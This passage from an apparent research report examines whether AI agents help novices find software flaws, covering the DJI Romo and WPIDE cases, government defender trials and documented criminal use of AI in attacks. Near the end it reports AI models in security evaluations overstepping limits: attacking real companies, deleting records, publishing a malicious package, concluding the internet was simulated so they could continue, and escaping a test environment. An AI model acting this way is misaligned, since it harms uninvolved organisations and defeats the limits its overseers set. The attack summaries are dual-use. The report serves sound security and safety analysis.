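Whether agents narrow the gap between beginners and experts depends partly on how one measures it. Suppose a beginner goes from finding one flaw a month to three, while an expert goes from ten to 15. The beginner's output has tripled and the expert's has risen by half, so the beginner is catching up in relative terms, but the gap between them has grown from nine flaws a month to 12.

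The reverse-engineering study is the best evidence that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts, because on average the novices caught up while the experts stayed at the same level. But some novices reached the experts' level with AI while others remained far behind. Basque and colleagues found that five of the ten people who did best with AI were novices, but so were nine of the ten who did worst. The student contest had a similar split between beginners who asked questions and beginners who kept asking for the flag.

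Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* has figures that seem to support both sides. In November 2025 the company, which sells security training and runs contests, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. The teams had three days to attempt 36 challenges. Across all teams, those with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of those without. Among the top 5% of each group the ratio was 1.69, and the best human-only team solved all 36 while the best AI team solved 32. AI seems to narrow the gap between weaker and stronger teams, since it made less difference among the strongest.

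The pattern was reversed for speed. In the top 5%, teams with AI finished challenges about four times as fast as their rivals. Lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops, according to a Hack The Box press release. The company's speed analysis counts only teams that solved a challenge, so a weak team that takes all day to solve one with AI may look slow next to the few weak teams that solved it without AI, even though it would have failed without it.

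The contest is weaker evidence than its size suggests because the teams chose whether to use AI. A team that sets up its own agents for a contest is probably more skilled, or at least more committed, than the average entrant. More than half of the human-only teams that attempted a challenge solved nothing. The elite comparison also rests on only six teams, the top 5% of 120.

Hack The Box, which sells training, did the analysis itself and recommends more training. Accounts of the results also conflict. According to the company's briefing, teams with AI were 43% faster across all teams that solved something, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were slightly slower on average.

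Yu and colleagues' trial was much better controlled, but it included only one pair at the lowest level of experience, so it can't show whether less skilled people gain more.

### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is that an attack fails unless every step succeeds, whereas understanding even half of a program is useful. If an attack has six steps and a beginner has a 60% chance of completing each one, the chance of completing all six is about 5%. If a chatbot raises the chance at each step to 70%, the total is still only 12%, and a trial with a few dozen people could easily miss the difference. At 90% per step, the total would be 53%. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the example shows how AI can help at every step and barely change the overall success rate until it becomes reliable enough for that rate to rise quickly.

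In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reused RAND's challenges to test Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and solving them all cost less than $20. People with chatbots had almost never completed the harder ones in eight hours. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they intervened only to get round programs that had stopped responding.

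The models were newer, but they also worked as agents, and Tang and colleagues have evidence that working as an agent helps by itself. They ran agents on the student contest using the same Claude models the contestants had. A commercial security agent with Sonnet 4.5 scored enough for second place, and Claude Code scored enough for third. The models could evidently do much more than most contestants got out of them by chatting.

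Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. Their instructions to the models support this, since a beginner could have written them. But no beginner took part, and no one was defending the target systems. As with other benchmarks, every challenge had a solution and success was easy to recognise. One model also used progress that another model had left on a target, so some of the times and costs may be lower than on a fresh system.

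Almost everyone failed the harder chains in the original trial, so these couldn't show whether AI helped novices more than experts. The same challenges are now too easy, because novices and experts using a current agent might both complete all of them, which would again show no difference between the two groups. AI may have closed the skill gap on self-contained tasks like these, where the agent can do all the work and check the answer.

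Measuring how much agents help beginners with harder work would require a trial in which beginners use current agents on open-ended targets. Yu and colleagues came closest, but all of their participants had done the job before. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests also need human defenders who can detect the attack and respond, which would make the tests much more expensive.

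## What have owners, hobbyists and researchers gained?

AI models have helped some owners use products in ways the makers never offered, and helped at least one person who does not code find a real flaw. The largest documented gains have gone to organisations that already had people to check the results and fix the software. Two cases from 2026 show what an individual can do, but nobody has counted the people who tried something similar and failed.

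### A robot vacuum and a game controller

Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo, a robot vacuum that costs about $2,000, with a PlayStation 5 controller instead of DJI's phone app because it sounded fun. He used Anthropic's Claude Code to work out how the app communicated with DJI's servers and to build his own remote-control app, according to a February 2026 interview with The Verge, reprinted in Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. He was steering the vacuum within an hour, according to TBPN Digest's *Sammy Azdoufal found a master key in his DJI vacuum* (2026), a summary of a later interview.

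To connect, the new app had to prove to DJI's servers that it belonged to a customer. Azdoufal used the credential from his own vacuum, which should have given him access only to that machine. The servers accepted it without checking which machines he owned, and treated him as the owner of thousands. He discovered this by accident when he asked for his battery level and received readings from other people's machines.

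The Romo has a camera and a microphone, and it maps the rooms it cleans. Azdoufal could see strangers' floor plans and roughly where they lived, and could have watched and listened inside their homes. He said he tested the camera access with a friend.

The Verge's reporter wondered at first whether Claude Code had made the robots up. A colleague was reviewing a Romo, so the reporter gave Azdoufal its serial number. Azdoufal correctly reported that the robot was cleaning the living room and had 80% of its battery left, then produced an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home.

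News reports put the number of machines at 6,700, 7,000 or more than 10,000, and these figures are compatible. During a demonstration for The Verge on 10 February, Azdoufal's software logged 6,700 vacuums in 24 countries in nine minutes, which many headlines rounded up to 7,000. TechSpot explained that the highest figure also includes several thousand portable power stations that used the same servers. All three figures count machines he could reach, not those he watched or steered.

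Descriptions of Azdoufal are harder to reconcile. Android Authority's *How one guy accidentally hacked all a company's robot vacuums* (2026) presented him as an ordinary owner trying out AI coding. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* called him a software engineer, as did Lichtenberg's *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (2026), which drew on the Popular Science article. TBPN Digest called him a security researcher. The Verge reported that he leads AI strategy at a holiday rental company, and he told The Verge that he is not a security professional. That makes him a non-expert in security, but he probably knew far more about software than most vacuum owners.

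DJI says its own staff found the flaw first. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* dates the discovery to a routine internal review in late January and adds that two independent researchers reported the same flaw afterwards. Azdoufal doubts this. DJI's claim remains unconfirmed because its public statements include nothing from January that an outsider could check. Both accounts may be partly right, since DJI had not announced the flaw and Azdoufal could have found it independently.

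The evidence about the repair is better. DJI installed a first fix on 8 February, but not on all of its servers. On 10 February DJI told The Verge that it had resolved the problem the week before. About half an hour later, Azdoufal showed the reporter thousands of vacuums that were still sending him data. By then DJI had blocked access to strangers' cameras, microphones and steering, but not to their floor plans. DJI completed a second fix the same day, and by the next morning Azdoufal's scanning software could not reach any vacuums.

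DJI found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. It had earlier told The Verge that nearly all the activity came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". Azdoufal had also found other flaws, at least one of which was still unfixed on 17 February, according to DroneXL (2026). DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reported that DJI had promised him $30,000 for one of his discoveries. DJI confirmed that it had paid a researcher, but did not say who or for which finding.

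### A reporter and a WordPress plugin

Azdoufal found his flaw by accident, whereas Greg Otto, a reporter at the security news site CyberScoop, went looking for one. Otto knew the basics of how the security industry works but did not code and had never searched for a vulnerability. He got the idea from a talk in which an OpenAI executive made finding flaws with AI sound remarkably easy. *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how he used two free AI models to find, test and report a flaw in software used by more than 40,000 websites, all in six hours.

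The software was WPIDE, a plugin, or add-on, that administrators of WordPress websites use to manage a site's files and edit its code. Google's Gemini Flash 3.8 helped Otto decide what kind of software to examine. Otto then followed the AI's directions on a MacBook, installing the plugin, opening its files and searching for a particular piece of text without knowing what it meant. The AI explained concepts as they came up, such as how WordPress checks that a request came from the right page. At least at the start, Otto was doing by hand the steps that a coding agent can do itself.

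An attacker could use the flaw in the WPIDE plugin to make a logged-in administrator's browser submit changes the administrator did not want. An earlier patch fixed only part of the problem, and version 3.6.5 fixed the rest, according to Otto's technical report *WPIDE ≤ 3.6.4* (2026).

Otto sent the finding to Patchstack, which keeps a public database of WordPress flaws. The report passed validation within 24 hours, and the flaw received a CVE number. Without that outside check, Otto would have had only the AI's conclusion and some tests that a beginner could easily misread. The six hours exclude the reviewer's time, which would count as checking time in the cost model.

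### What the two cases prove

Azdoufal's case shows that someone outside the security profession can use an agent to reverse-engineer how a commercial product communicates with its servers. It is weaker evidence that agents are good at finding flaws, because once the app worked, the servers sent back other people's data without any further search. Any curious customer who got such an app working might have seen the same thing, but few would have managed it before coding agents.

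Otto's case is stronger evidence about finding flaws, because Otto set out to find one and could not have read the code without help. But WordPress plugins come as source code, so Otto did no reverse engineering. The case shows little about what Otto could do with a compiled program or a product that runs mostly on its maker's servers.

Neither case shows how often people succeed, because news coverage leaves out failed searches and harmless successes. A reporter who spent six hours and found nothing would probably not have published the result, and Azdoufal would not have made the news if his controller had moved only his own vacuum. If the press reported ten such discoveries in a year, a newspaper reader could not tell whether they came from 20 attempts, a success rate of 50%, or from 20,000, a rate of 0.05%.

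Otto suspects that thousands of other people are discovering they can do this too. Wrigley (2026), in *Rudy Faile on How WordPress Is Fighting Exploding AI-Driven Vulnerabilities*, provides some indirect support by discussing an AI-driven surge in reports of WordPress flaws. However, many of those reports could be false, and professionals may have sent a large share of them. Randomised trials are a better guide to the average effect.

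Both people also had advantages that most beginners lack. Azdoufal works in technology, and Otto writes about security for a living, so Otto was more likely than most people to know that a flaw needs outside confirmation. Even Azdoufal struggled to report what he found, according to TBPN Digest's summary of his account. He said DJI's website for reporting flaws was entirely in Chinese, and the company replied only after he posted about the problem publicly. DJI, however, says the two independent researchers reported the flaw through its reporting programme.

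### Owners who want to change or check what they bought

An owner who wants a product to do something new can recognise success much more easily than someone searching for flaws. Azdoufal can tell that his app works if the vacuum moves when he presses a button, but a beginner may not know whether a vulnerability reported by an agent is real. Agents should therefore be more dependable for connecting and repairing products than for auditing their security, at least for beginners.

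The same method could get a device working again after its maker has shut down the servers it relies on. The owner would have an agent work out what messages the device expects and write a small program to supply them. The method could also connect two products that were not designed to work together. The evidence for these gains is mostly anecdotal. People who get an old device working again seldom report it, so it is hard to estimate how many have done so.

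A homemade connection that uses the maker's servers works only as long as the servers accept it, so a security fix may break a connection the owner depends on. When DJI closed the flaw, Azdoufal's scanning software lost contact with every vacuum, including his own, although he could still drive his Romo with a game controller.

Owners can also use agents to learn what a product does inside their homes. Azdoufal found that he could view his own Romo's camera feed without entering its security PIN. Gonzague Dambricourt, the technology chief of a French consulting firm, tried a limited version of Azdoufal's app and told The Verge that he could watch his own Romo's camera feed before he had paired it with the app. Both findings would matter to anyone deciding whether to keep a Romo at home.

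It can be hard to keep such an audit to one's own device. Azdoufal received strangers' data after asking about one battery. An owner has to recognise when this happens and stop. Whether the law protects such tinkering is a separate question. The owner also sees only the messages the device sends and receives, so they could confirm that a vacuum encrypts its video in transit but not find out which of the maker's employees can watch it afterwards.

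### Independent researchers

People who already know how to find flaws mainly save time. Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber, used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a serious flaw in WordPress itself for $25. Brokers, who buy and resell working exploits, offer $500,000 for an exploit of this kind, or 20,000 times what it cost to find (Kues, 2026, *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE*).

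The comparison leaves out most of what a beginner would need. The $25 does not cover Kues's time or the years of practice that help a professional decide what to ask and which answers to believe.

If more people search for flaws, each of them may also earn less. DJI reports that more than 300 researchers have sent it findings in nearly a decade. If agents let ten times as many people search, more of them will find the same flaws. DJI says this already happened with the Romo, when its staff and two outside researchers all found the same problem. Reward schemes usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, so the others may earn nothing for their work.

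### Large defenders

Organisations that own their software and employ people to maintain it have gained most clearly. They can check a finding, change the code and send out the repair without persuading anyone else. Mozilla reported in April 2026 that version 150 of its Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Because these flaws were repaired, the count is much better evidence of a security benefit than a count of suspected flaws. Mozilla is an unusual case, because it has its own security engineers and most copies of Firefox update automatically.

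The UK government describes a broader trial of its own in *When AI Leaves the Lab*. For a month, teams from nine government organisations used leading AI models to search code that departments had already made public. They met every week, with specialists from AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on hand. Each team built its own system, and the others could copy whatever worked.

One team passed each collection of code through six agents in turn. Each agent read and challenged the previous one's conclusions, and one downgraded a finding after confirming that a backup protection was in place. A member of the team then checked every line and dealt with the false positives. Another team ran conventional scanning tools first and gave the results to AI models as leads. A third team turned lessons from an audit of hundreds of services into reusable instructions so other staff could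 repeat the audit the same way.

The teams produced 407 findings and spent £13,000 on model usage, or about £32 per finding. That figure excludes staff time and includes some weaknesses that departments already knew about and had other protections against, so it understates the cost of finding a new, confirmed flaw. The government fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Its account does not give the number of critical findings or how many of the less serious ones the departments fixed.

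The organisers concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how people used it. They found that many leading and near-leading models scanned code about equally well when the tasks were well designed. The trial used readable source code, whereas the reverse-engineering tests, in which GPT-6 Astra was far ahead, used compiled programs. An organisation checking its own code may therefore not need the most expensive model, but an owner investigating a finished gadget might.

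Checking was the bottleneck because agents raised possible flaws much faster than people could confirm them. Poorly planned searches also added work for security teams that were already stretched. The trial's best findings still depended heavily on people who could break the problem into parts and knew how each service worked.

### Small organisations without a security team

The trial's model costs came to about £1,400 per organisation. A small business or charity might be able to afford that, but it would lack the specialists to decide which findings were real. If an agent gave a village charity 45 findings, roughly the average per organisation in the trial, the charity may have nobody who can check them.

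Small organisations also write little of the software they use. A charity's website might consist of WordPress, a dozen plugins and a few pages of custom code. An agent could usefully check the custom code and the site's settings, but if it found a flaw in a plugin, the charity would have to report it and wait for a fix, or switch the plugin off. For most small organisations, installing updates promptly probably improves security more than searching for new flaws.

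Agents could help more after a site has been hacked. Michael Andersen, who works for a web company, spent much of the summer of 2026 cleaning up hacked WordPress sites. *The summer AI started finding holes in WordPress* (Andersen, 2026) describes how he read unfamiliar code slowly, without knowing what to look for. On one site, the intruder had added code at line 2002 of a file that comes with every copy of WordPress and that nobody normally opens. An agent can quickly compare such a file with a clean copy, and a small organisation could ask for this in plain language. The organisation would still need someone to work out how the intruder got in.

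Small organisations also benefit when other people find flaws in software they use. A charity that runs WPIDE is safer because of Otto's report once it installs the new version, even if it doesn't use AI itself.

### Do more searchers make products safer?

One argument for giving many people these tools is that careless makers can no longer assume nobody will look for flaws in their products. Both 2026 cases support this, because in each an outsider showed that an earlier fix was incomplete. DJI said it had fixed the Romo flaw when thousands of vacuums were still sending data to Azdoufal, and WPIDE's earlier patch had left sites exposed. A maker may stop looking once it has released a fix, so extra searchers can help even when the company already knows about the problem.

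Public exposure can also change how a company treats the people who report flaws. In 2017 the researcher Kevin Finisterre found that DJI's developers had left access keys in public code that let him reach customers' flight logs and passport scans. According to DroneXL, whose writer covered the dispute at the time, DJI promised Finisterre $30,000, offered him a contract that lawyers called unsignable, and then threatened him with legal action. In 2026 DJI publicly acknowledged that outside researchers' reports had helped with the repair, and it promised Azdoufal the same sum. But DroneXL's writer considers the two failures essentially the same, because both times DJI had neglected to control who could reach data on its servers.

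Another objection is that the public already has plenty of evidence about careless makers. In *Hacking a Robot Vacuum*, the security expert Schneier (2026) said of the Romo case that everyone already knew connected devices were horribly insecure. One of his readers replied that what matters is how many people outside the field still don't know. A story about strangers' cameras may reach those people, but it can't help them choose a safer vacuum unless someone has tested the alternatives. South Korean government agencies did so in 2025 and found camera or photo flaws in vacuums from Dreame, Ecovacs and Narwal, while Samsung and LG models received high marks.

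Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and the repair reaches the people at risk. The UK government lists this among the main lessons of its trial. Many users can remain exposed even after a patch is released. *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress vulnerabilities* (Constantin, 2026) reported that attackers were exploiting two WordPress flaws on a mass scale in July 2026, although patches were already available. AI had helped find the weakness and turn it into an attack. Attackers exploited a flaw in the WP Rocket plugin within days of its patch, according to *Critical WordPress WP Rocket Vulnerability Exploited Days After Patching* (Arghire, 2026). *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) reported that attempted attacks on PHP, the programming language behind WordPress, surged in October as details of an AI-discovered flaw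 leaked.

The benefit of a discovery therefore depends partly on who has to install the fix. DJI changed its own servers, so its customers were protected without doing anything. WPIDE's maker could only publish a new version, which each site had to install, automatically or by hand. If 80% of the plugin's 40,000 sites did so within a month, 8,000 would still have the flaw, and by then anyone could read about it in the public catalogue.

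## What misuse and accidental harm has been documented?

Investigators have documented a few people who used AI to commit computer crimes they probably couldn't have committed before. They have documented more cases in which AI sped up the work of criminals and spies who already had the skills. Most of these attackers used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and known flaws. Agents have also broken into real companies during tests without anyone intending it, so a beginner using an agent might break into one by accident.

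Nearly all the detailed accounts come from AI companies and other large technology firms. An AI company can read what an attacker typed, so it knows more than most investigators about what the AI contributed. But it sees little of what the attacker did elsewhere, and it chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, presents its cases as the most notable the company found, not as typical misuse.

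### Attackers who may have needed the AI

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, one attacker or a very small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. A firewall controls what traffic passes between an organisation's network and the internet. AWS's investigation, *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker could run standard hacking tools and automate routine tasks, but couldn't fix a failed exploit or improvise when a plan went wrong.

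The attacker got in through login pages for administrators that the firewalls' owners had left open to the internet, protected only by a weak or reused password. The attacker did not use any flaw in the firewalls themselves. Searching the whole internet for such firewalls is tedious but not difficult, and the attacker used at least two commercial AI services to help write the software and plan each stage. The attacker once gave an AI service the complete layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to get further in. AWS says so much custom software would normally suggest a well-funded team of developers.

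The attacker copied the complete password databases of several organisations and targeted their backups, which criminals often do before demanding a ransom. AWS does not report any ransom demand. When the attacker encountered up-to-date software or a well-protected network, the attempt usually failed and the attacker moved on to an easier victim.

The evidence for the AI's role is strong, because the attacker left AI-written plans and source code on a publicly accessible server. AWS knows much less about who the attacker was, but infers from the Russian notes and seemingly indiscriminate choice of victims that it was a Russian speaker who wanted money and had no known link to a government. Someone who can run standard hacking tools could probably have broken into some of these firewalls without AI, but AWS thinks an operation of this size would otherwise have required a larger and more skilled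 team.

A ransomware seller in Britain is a clearer example of a new attacker. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for restoring them. The seller had advertised packages on criminal forums since at least January 2025, priced from $400 to $1,200. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the seller seemed unable to write the encryption, hide the program from security software or fix problems without Claude. Anthropic presumably inferred this from the seller's requests, but people sometimes ask an AI for things they could do more slowly themselves. Anthropic identified no victims, so people outside the investigation can't tell how much harm the ransomware did.

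In spring 2026, a lone French speaker used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the attacker broke into at least 14. The stolen data included about 140,000 records containing people's political opinions. The attacker combined data from these break-ins with earlier leaks and built a hidden website where visitors could search by name for people linked to a political movement. Claude also helped develop an exploit for a previously undocumented WordPress flaw, and the exploit worked on at least four sites.

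Anthropic says AI can now turn low-level activists like this one into the equivalent of a well-resourced hacking group. But it does not assess what this person could do without AI. Someone who can direct several agents, hide behind stolen accounts and test an exploit in a practice environment may well have been a capable programmer already. The case is good evidence that one person can now do a team's work, but weaker evidence that a beginner could.

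### Attackers who already had the skills

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. It let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login check, such as a code from a phone. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the people behind the exploit as prominent cybercriminals who were planning a mass attack together.

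Google is highly confident that an AI model helped the attackers find the flaw and build the exploit, though it doesn't think the model was its own Gemini. The code had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and a severity score that the AI had apparently made up. These details are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but a person could have found the flaw and used AI only to write the exploit. Google also argues that the flaw came from a developer's mistaken assumption about whom to trust, and that language models are good at noticing that kind of mistake, whereas fuzzers look for crashes.

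The exploit is not known to have caused any harm. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and the maker has since issued a patch. Google believes it may have stopped the attack before it started. The criminals' own mistakes probably also got in the way, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

Anthropic's reports from 2025 and 2026 describe several other attackers who appear to have been capable already.

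| Attacker | Skill without AI | What the AI did | Reported harm | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortionist, 2025 | Not assessed, but gave the agent preferred attack methods | Broke into networks, sorted stolen data, wrote ransom notes | At least 17 organisations potentially affected in a month; some demands above $500,000 | No identity published |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Established criminals | Searched for leaked passwords, explored networks, copied data | Over a terabyte taken from one company; data on about 200 client organisations taken through another | Suspected affiliates of a known group |
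| Chinese-speaking group, 2026 | Included two computing students, one with a security internship | Reverse-engineered security products, developed exploits, ran searches | About 50 organisations targeted; student and citizen records stolen | Two identified as students; group probably based in Changsha |
| Russian espionage group, 2026 | Professional spies | Ran phishing campaigns, rebuilt malicious software after detection | Over 20 organisations targeted; more than 300,000 identity records stolen from one | Consistent with public reports linking it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group |

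The Chinese-speaking group used agents to do work that used to require a reverse-engineering specialist. The agents examined the compiled software of network devices, suggested possible flaws and tested exploits on copies in a lab. One of these efforts produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also confirmed several new flaws in a major security product.

The Russian group also used AI much as curious owners do. It stole software for a military drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it, which revealed the supplier network and an unannounced product. It also found that some camera-streaming services did not properly check who was allowed to watch, and used this flaw to access victims' live video. Azdoufal had found much the same flaw in his vacuum.

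In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to break into government and infrastructure targets in several countries, with the agent carrying out many stages of the attack by itself. By September 2026, people could download free software that reproduced much of the group's set-up. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described malicious programs that used AI to alter their own behaviour while running.

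### How much an attacker's skill still matters

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a risk score out of 100, based on who the attacker seemed to be, how much the AI contributed, and what harm resulted or could have resulted. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

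An attacker's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the differences in the other parts. ITPro reported that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average, compared with about 20 for the most skilled. Attackers used Claude Code in 80% of the accounts, so agents were already the usual tool.

These figures show that people with little skill now attempt many of the same things as experts. The score measures how worrying the activity is, not whether an attack worked. Only 6.5% of the accounts used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, while 69% used it to prepare tools such as malicious software. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They included only banned accounts with enough detail to analyse, which leaves out attackers who avoided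 notice or used other companies' models.

### Do criminals need new flaws?

Sceptics argue that a shortage of new flaws never held criminals back, because those who can break in through old flaws have little reason to look for new ones. The firewall attacker broke into 600 devices by exploiting only weak passwords. The software flaws behind the breaches in the 2026 edition of the telecoms company Verizon's annual data breach analysis were mostly old, and the law firm Mintz's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) describes them as known vulnerabilities. According to OffSeq's *Verizon DBIR 2026*, organisations had fully patched only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, and the median time to patch one completely was 43 days.

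Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) give the most thorough statement of this view in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* They searched an archive of criminal forums for discussions of AI from November 2022 to December 2025 and found 97,895 threads. A language model classified about 2,600 of these as related to coding with AI. The researchers read all of those and 600 others chosen by other methods, and one researcher read more than 20,000 more.

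The study found little sign that AI had made it easier to get into cybercrime. Forum members who could already program used it to check for errors and look things up, as other programmers do. Beginners got little out of it because they could already download or buy ready-made attack tools. Many also joined for the company and to learn from other members, which a chatbot could not replace. Euronews (2026) quoted the study's finding that many forum users described the tools as "not particularly useful".

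This seems to contradict the trial in which AI helped novice reverse engineers much more than experts. But the novices in that trial had to understand an unfamiliar program, and without AI they had only their own knowledge and a decompiler. A would-be criminal who just wants to attack someone can use someone else's script, so AI helps only if it works better than the script.

Hughes and colleagues think the harder parts of cybercrime are mostly dull business problems. Criminals have to turn stolen data into money, manage customers and keep operating while police and security firms try to stop them. If those problems limit the amount of crime, a tenfold increase in available flaws might barely affect that amount.

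However, the study covers the criminal underground and leaves out organised crime groups and states. Its data also end before the much stronger agents of 2026 appeared. The ShinyHunters affiliates and the firewall attacker were both active after that cutoff. People who have found a profitable use for AI may also keep quiet about it.

The main reply to the sceptics is that AI changes which victims are worth attacking. An attack is worthwhile financially if its chance of success times the likely payment exceeds its cost. Suppose a criminal has a 2% chance of extracting $10,000 from a small company, an expected gain of $200. If the attack takes ten hours and the criminal values each hour at $30, it costs $300 and isn't worthwhile. If an agent does most of the work for $10 and the criminal spends only half an hour, the cost falls to $25. Thousands of companies once too small to bother with would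 become worth attacking, even with old methods.

Anthropic argues from its own cases that cheap labour can increase the number of victims without any new flaws. None of the operations it investigated depended on an entirely new technique, but some break-ins took only two or three hours, and individuals handled dozens of victims at once. Anthropic agrees with the sceptics that familiar methods are enough, but disagrees with them about the consequences.

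The same reasoning applies to obscure products. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords their developers had left inside. No criminal would have read through that many apps by hand, so the maker of an obscure app could once assume that nobody was looking. The affiliate searched the apps with an ordinary scanning program, however, so AI may be only partly responsible. Anthropic claims more broadly that AI makes unusual systems easy to understand, so obscurity no longer protects them.

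Newly discovered flaws would matter most against victims who keep their software up to date. The firewall attacker could not get past patches and closed connections. An agent that could reliably supply a working zero-day would have removed that limit. The agents available to the public in early 2026 evidently did not do this for the attacker, but the best models have improved greatly since then.

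Counts of attacks do not yet show how much AI has contributed. The share of breaches in Verizon's data that began with a software flaw rose from 20% to 31% in a year, while the share that began with stolen or misused passwords fell from 22% to 13%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. This was the first time in 19 years that flaws had overtaken passwords. Verizon says in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that AI is shortening the time attackers need from months to hours.

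However, the incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so they cannot reflect Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 or anything later. The share of breaches caused by flaws can also rise without any increase in attacks. If flaws caused 20 of 100 breaches one year and 20 of 65 the next, their share would rise from 20% to 31%. Google's count of zero-days that attackers used before a patch was public does not show a surge either, since it was lower in 2025 than in 2023.

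The evidence for 2026 is mostly from individual campaigns, including the attacks on PHP after details of a flaw found by AI leaked. If Verizon keeps the same schedule, its next report will cover November 2025 to October 2026 and give a better idea of whether attacks have increased since agents became much stronger.

### Breaking in without meaning to

People can also do harm with an agent without meaning to. An agent may carry out dozens of steps in a few minutes, and a beginner may not realise that one of them involves somebody else's computer. Azdoufal reached strangers' vacuums by accident, and even the experienced testers in the matched-pair trial often failed to keep their agents within the permitted systems. Guru and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an inexperienced user, while experimenting with a coding agent, accidentally creates an exploit that can spread by itself.

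The most detailed evidence that agents misjudge such limits comes from accidents in Anthropic's testing. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that four Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises. The agents were told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems they were allowed to attack.

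In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, the agent had trouble reaching the practice target and attacked the real company instead. It downloaded user data and deleted records. It wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but treated it as part of the exercise because the names matched and the agent could reach it. When Anthropic repeated parts of these runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

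Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public collection that programmers install code from, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The model then used passwords from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. According to Anthropic's first account of these events, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model initially noted that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

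An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Its stopping may have been luck, since it usually continued when Anthropic re-ran the exercise from the same point. In the remaining case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

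In July, Anthropic blamed the first three incidents mainly on the faulty setup, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It then built a test of a similar situation in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

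In a separate test, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model again took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so a faulty connection can't explain every such incident. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment through a zero-day and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. McKerchar (2026), of the security company Sophos, argues that ordinary security measures still decide the outcome of such incidents. Anthropic's account partly supports this, because in the first three incidents Claude got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords.

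Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In the tests, the models had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards that come with released products. Anthropic found that the automatic checks in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied closely.

But an owner who asks an agent to find a way into a gadget is also telling it to attack something, and may give it equally vague limits. The gadget's app might use servers belonging to its maker, a hosting company and a map provider, none of which the owner has permission to test. An agent that assumes that every system it can reach is a permitted target could attack all three. Clear limits should help, judging by Opus 4.7's response to the added clues, but a beginner may not know enough about the product to set them. An open-weight model may also run without any of the safeguards that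 Anthropic relies on.

The owner might not find out afterwards either. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions. The earliest intrusion, in January 2026, went undiscovered until August, even though Anthropic's testing partner builds such exercises professionally.

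## What happens to the people who must check and fix the reported flaws?

A beginner with an agent can also cause trouble by sending a maintainer a list of flaws that may not exist. By early 2026, worthless AI-written reports had led some projects to stop paying people who report flaws. Many later reports were accurate, which was better for users but gave maintainers even more work, because they must fix real flaws as well as check the reports.

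### Why the checking falls on maintainers

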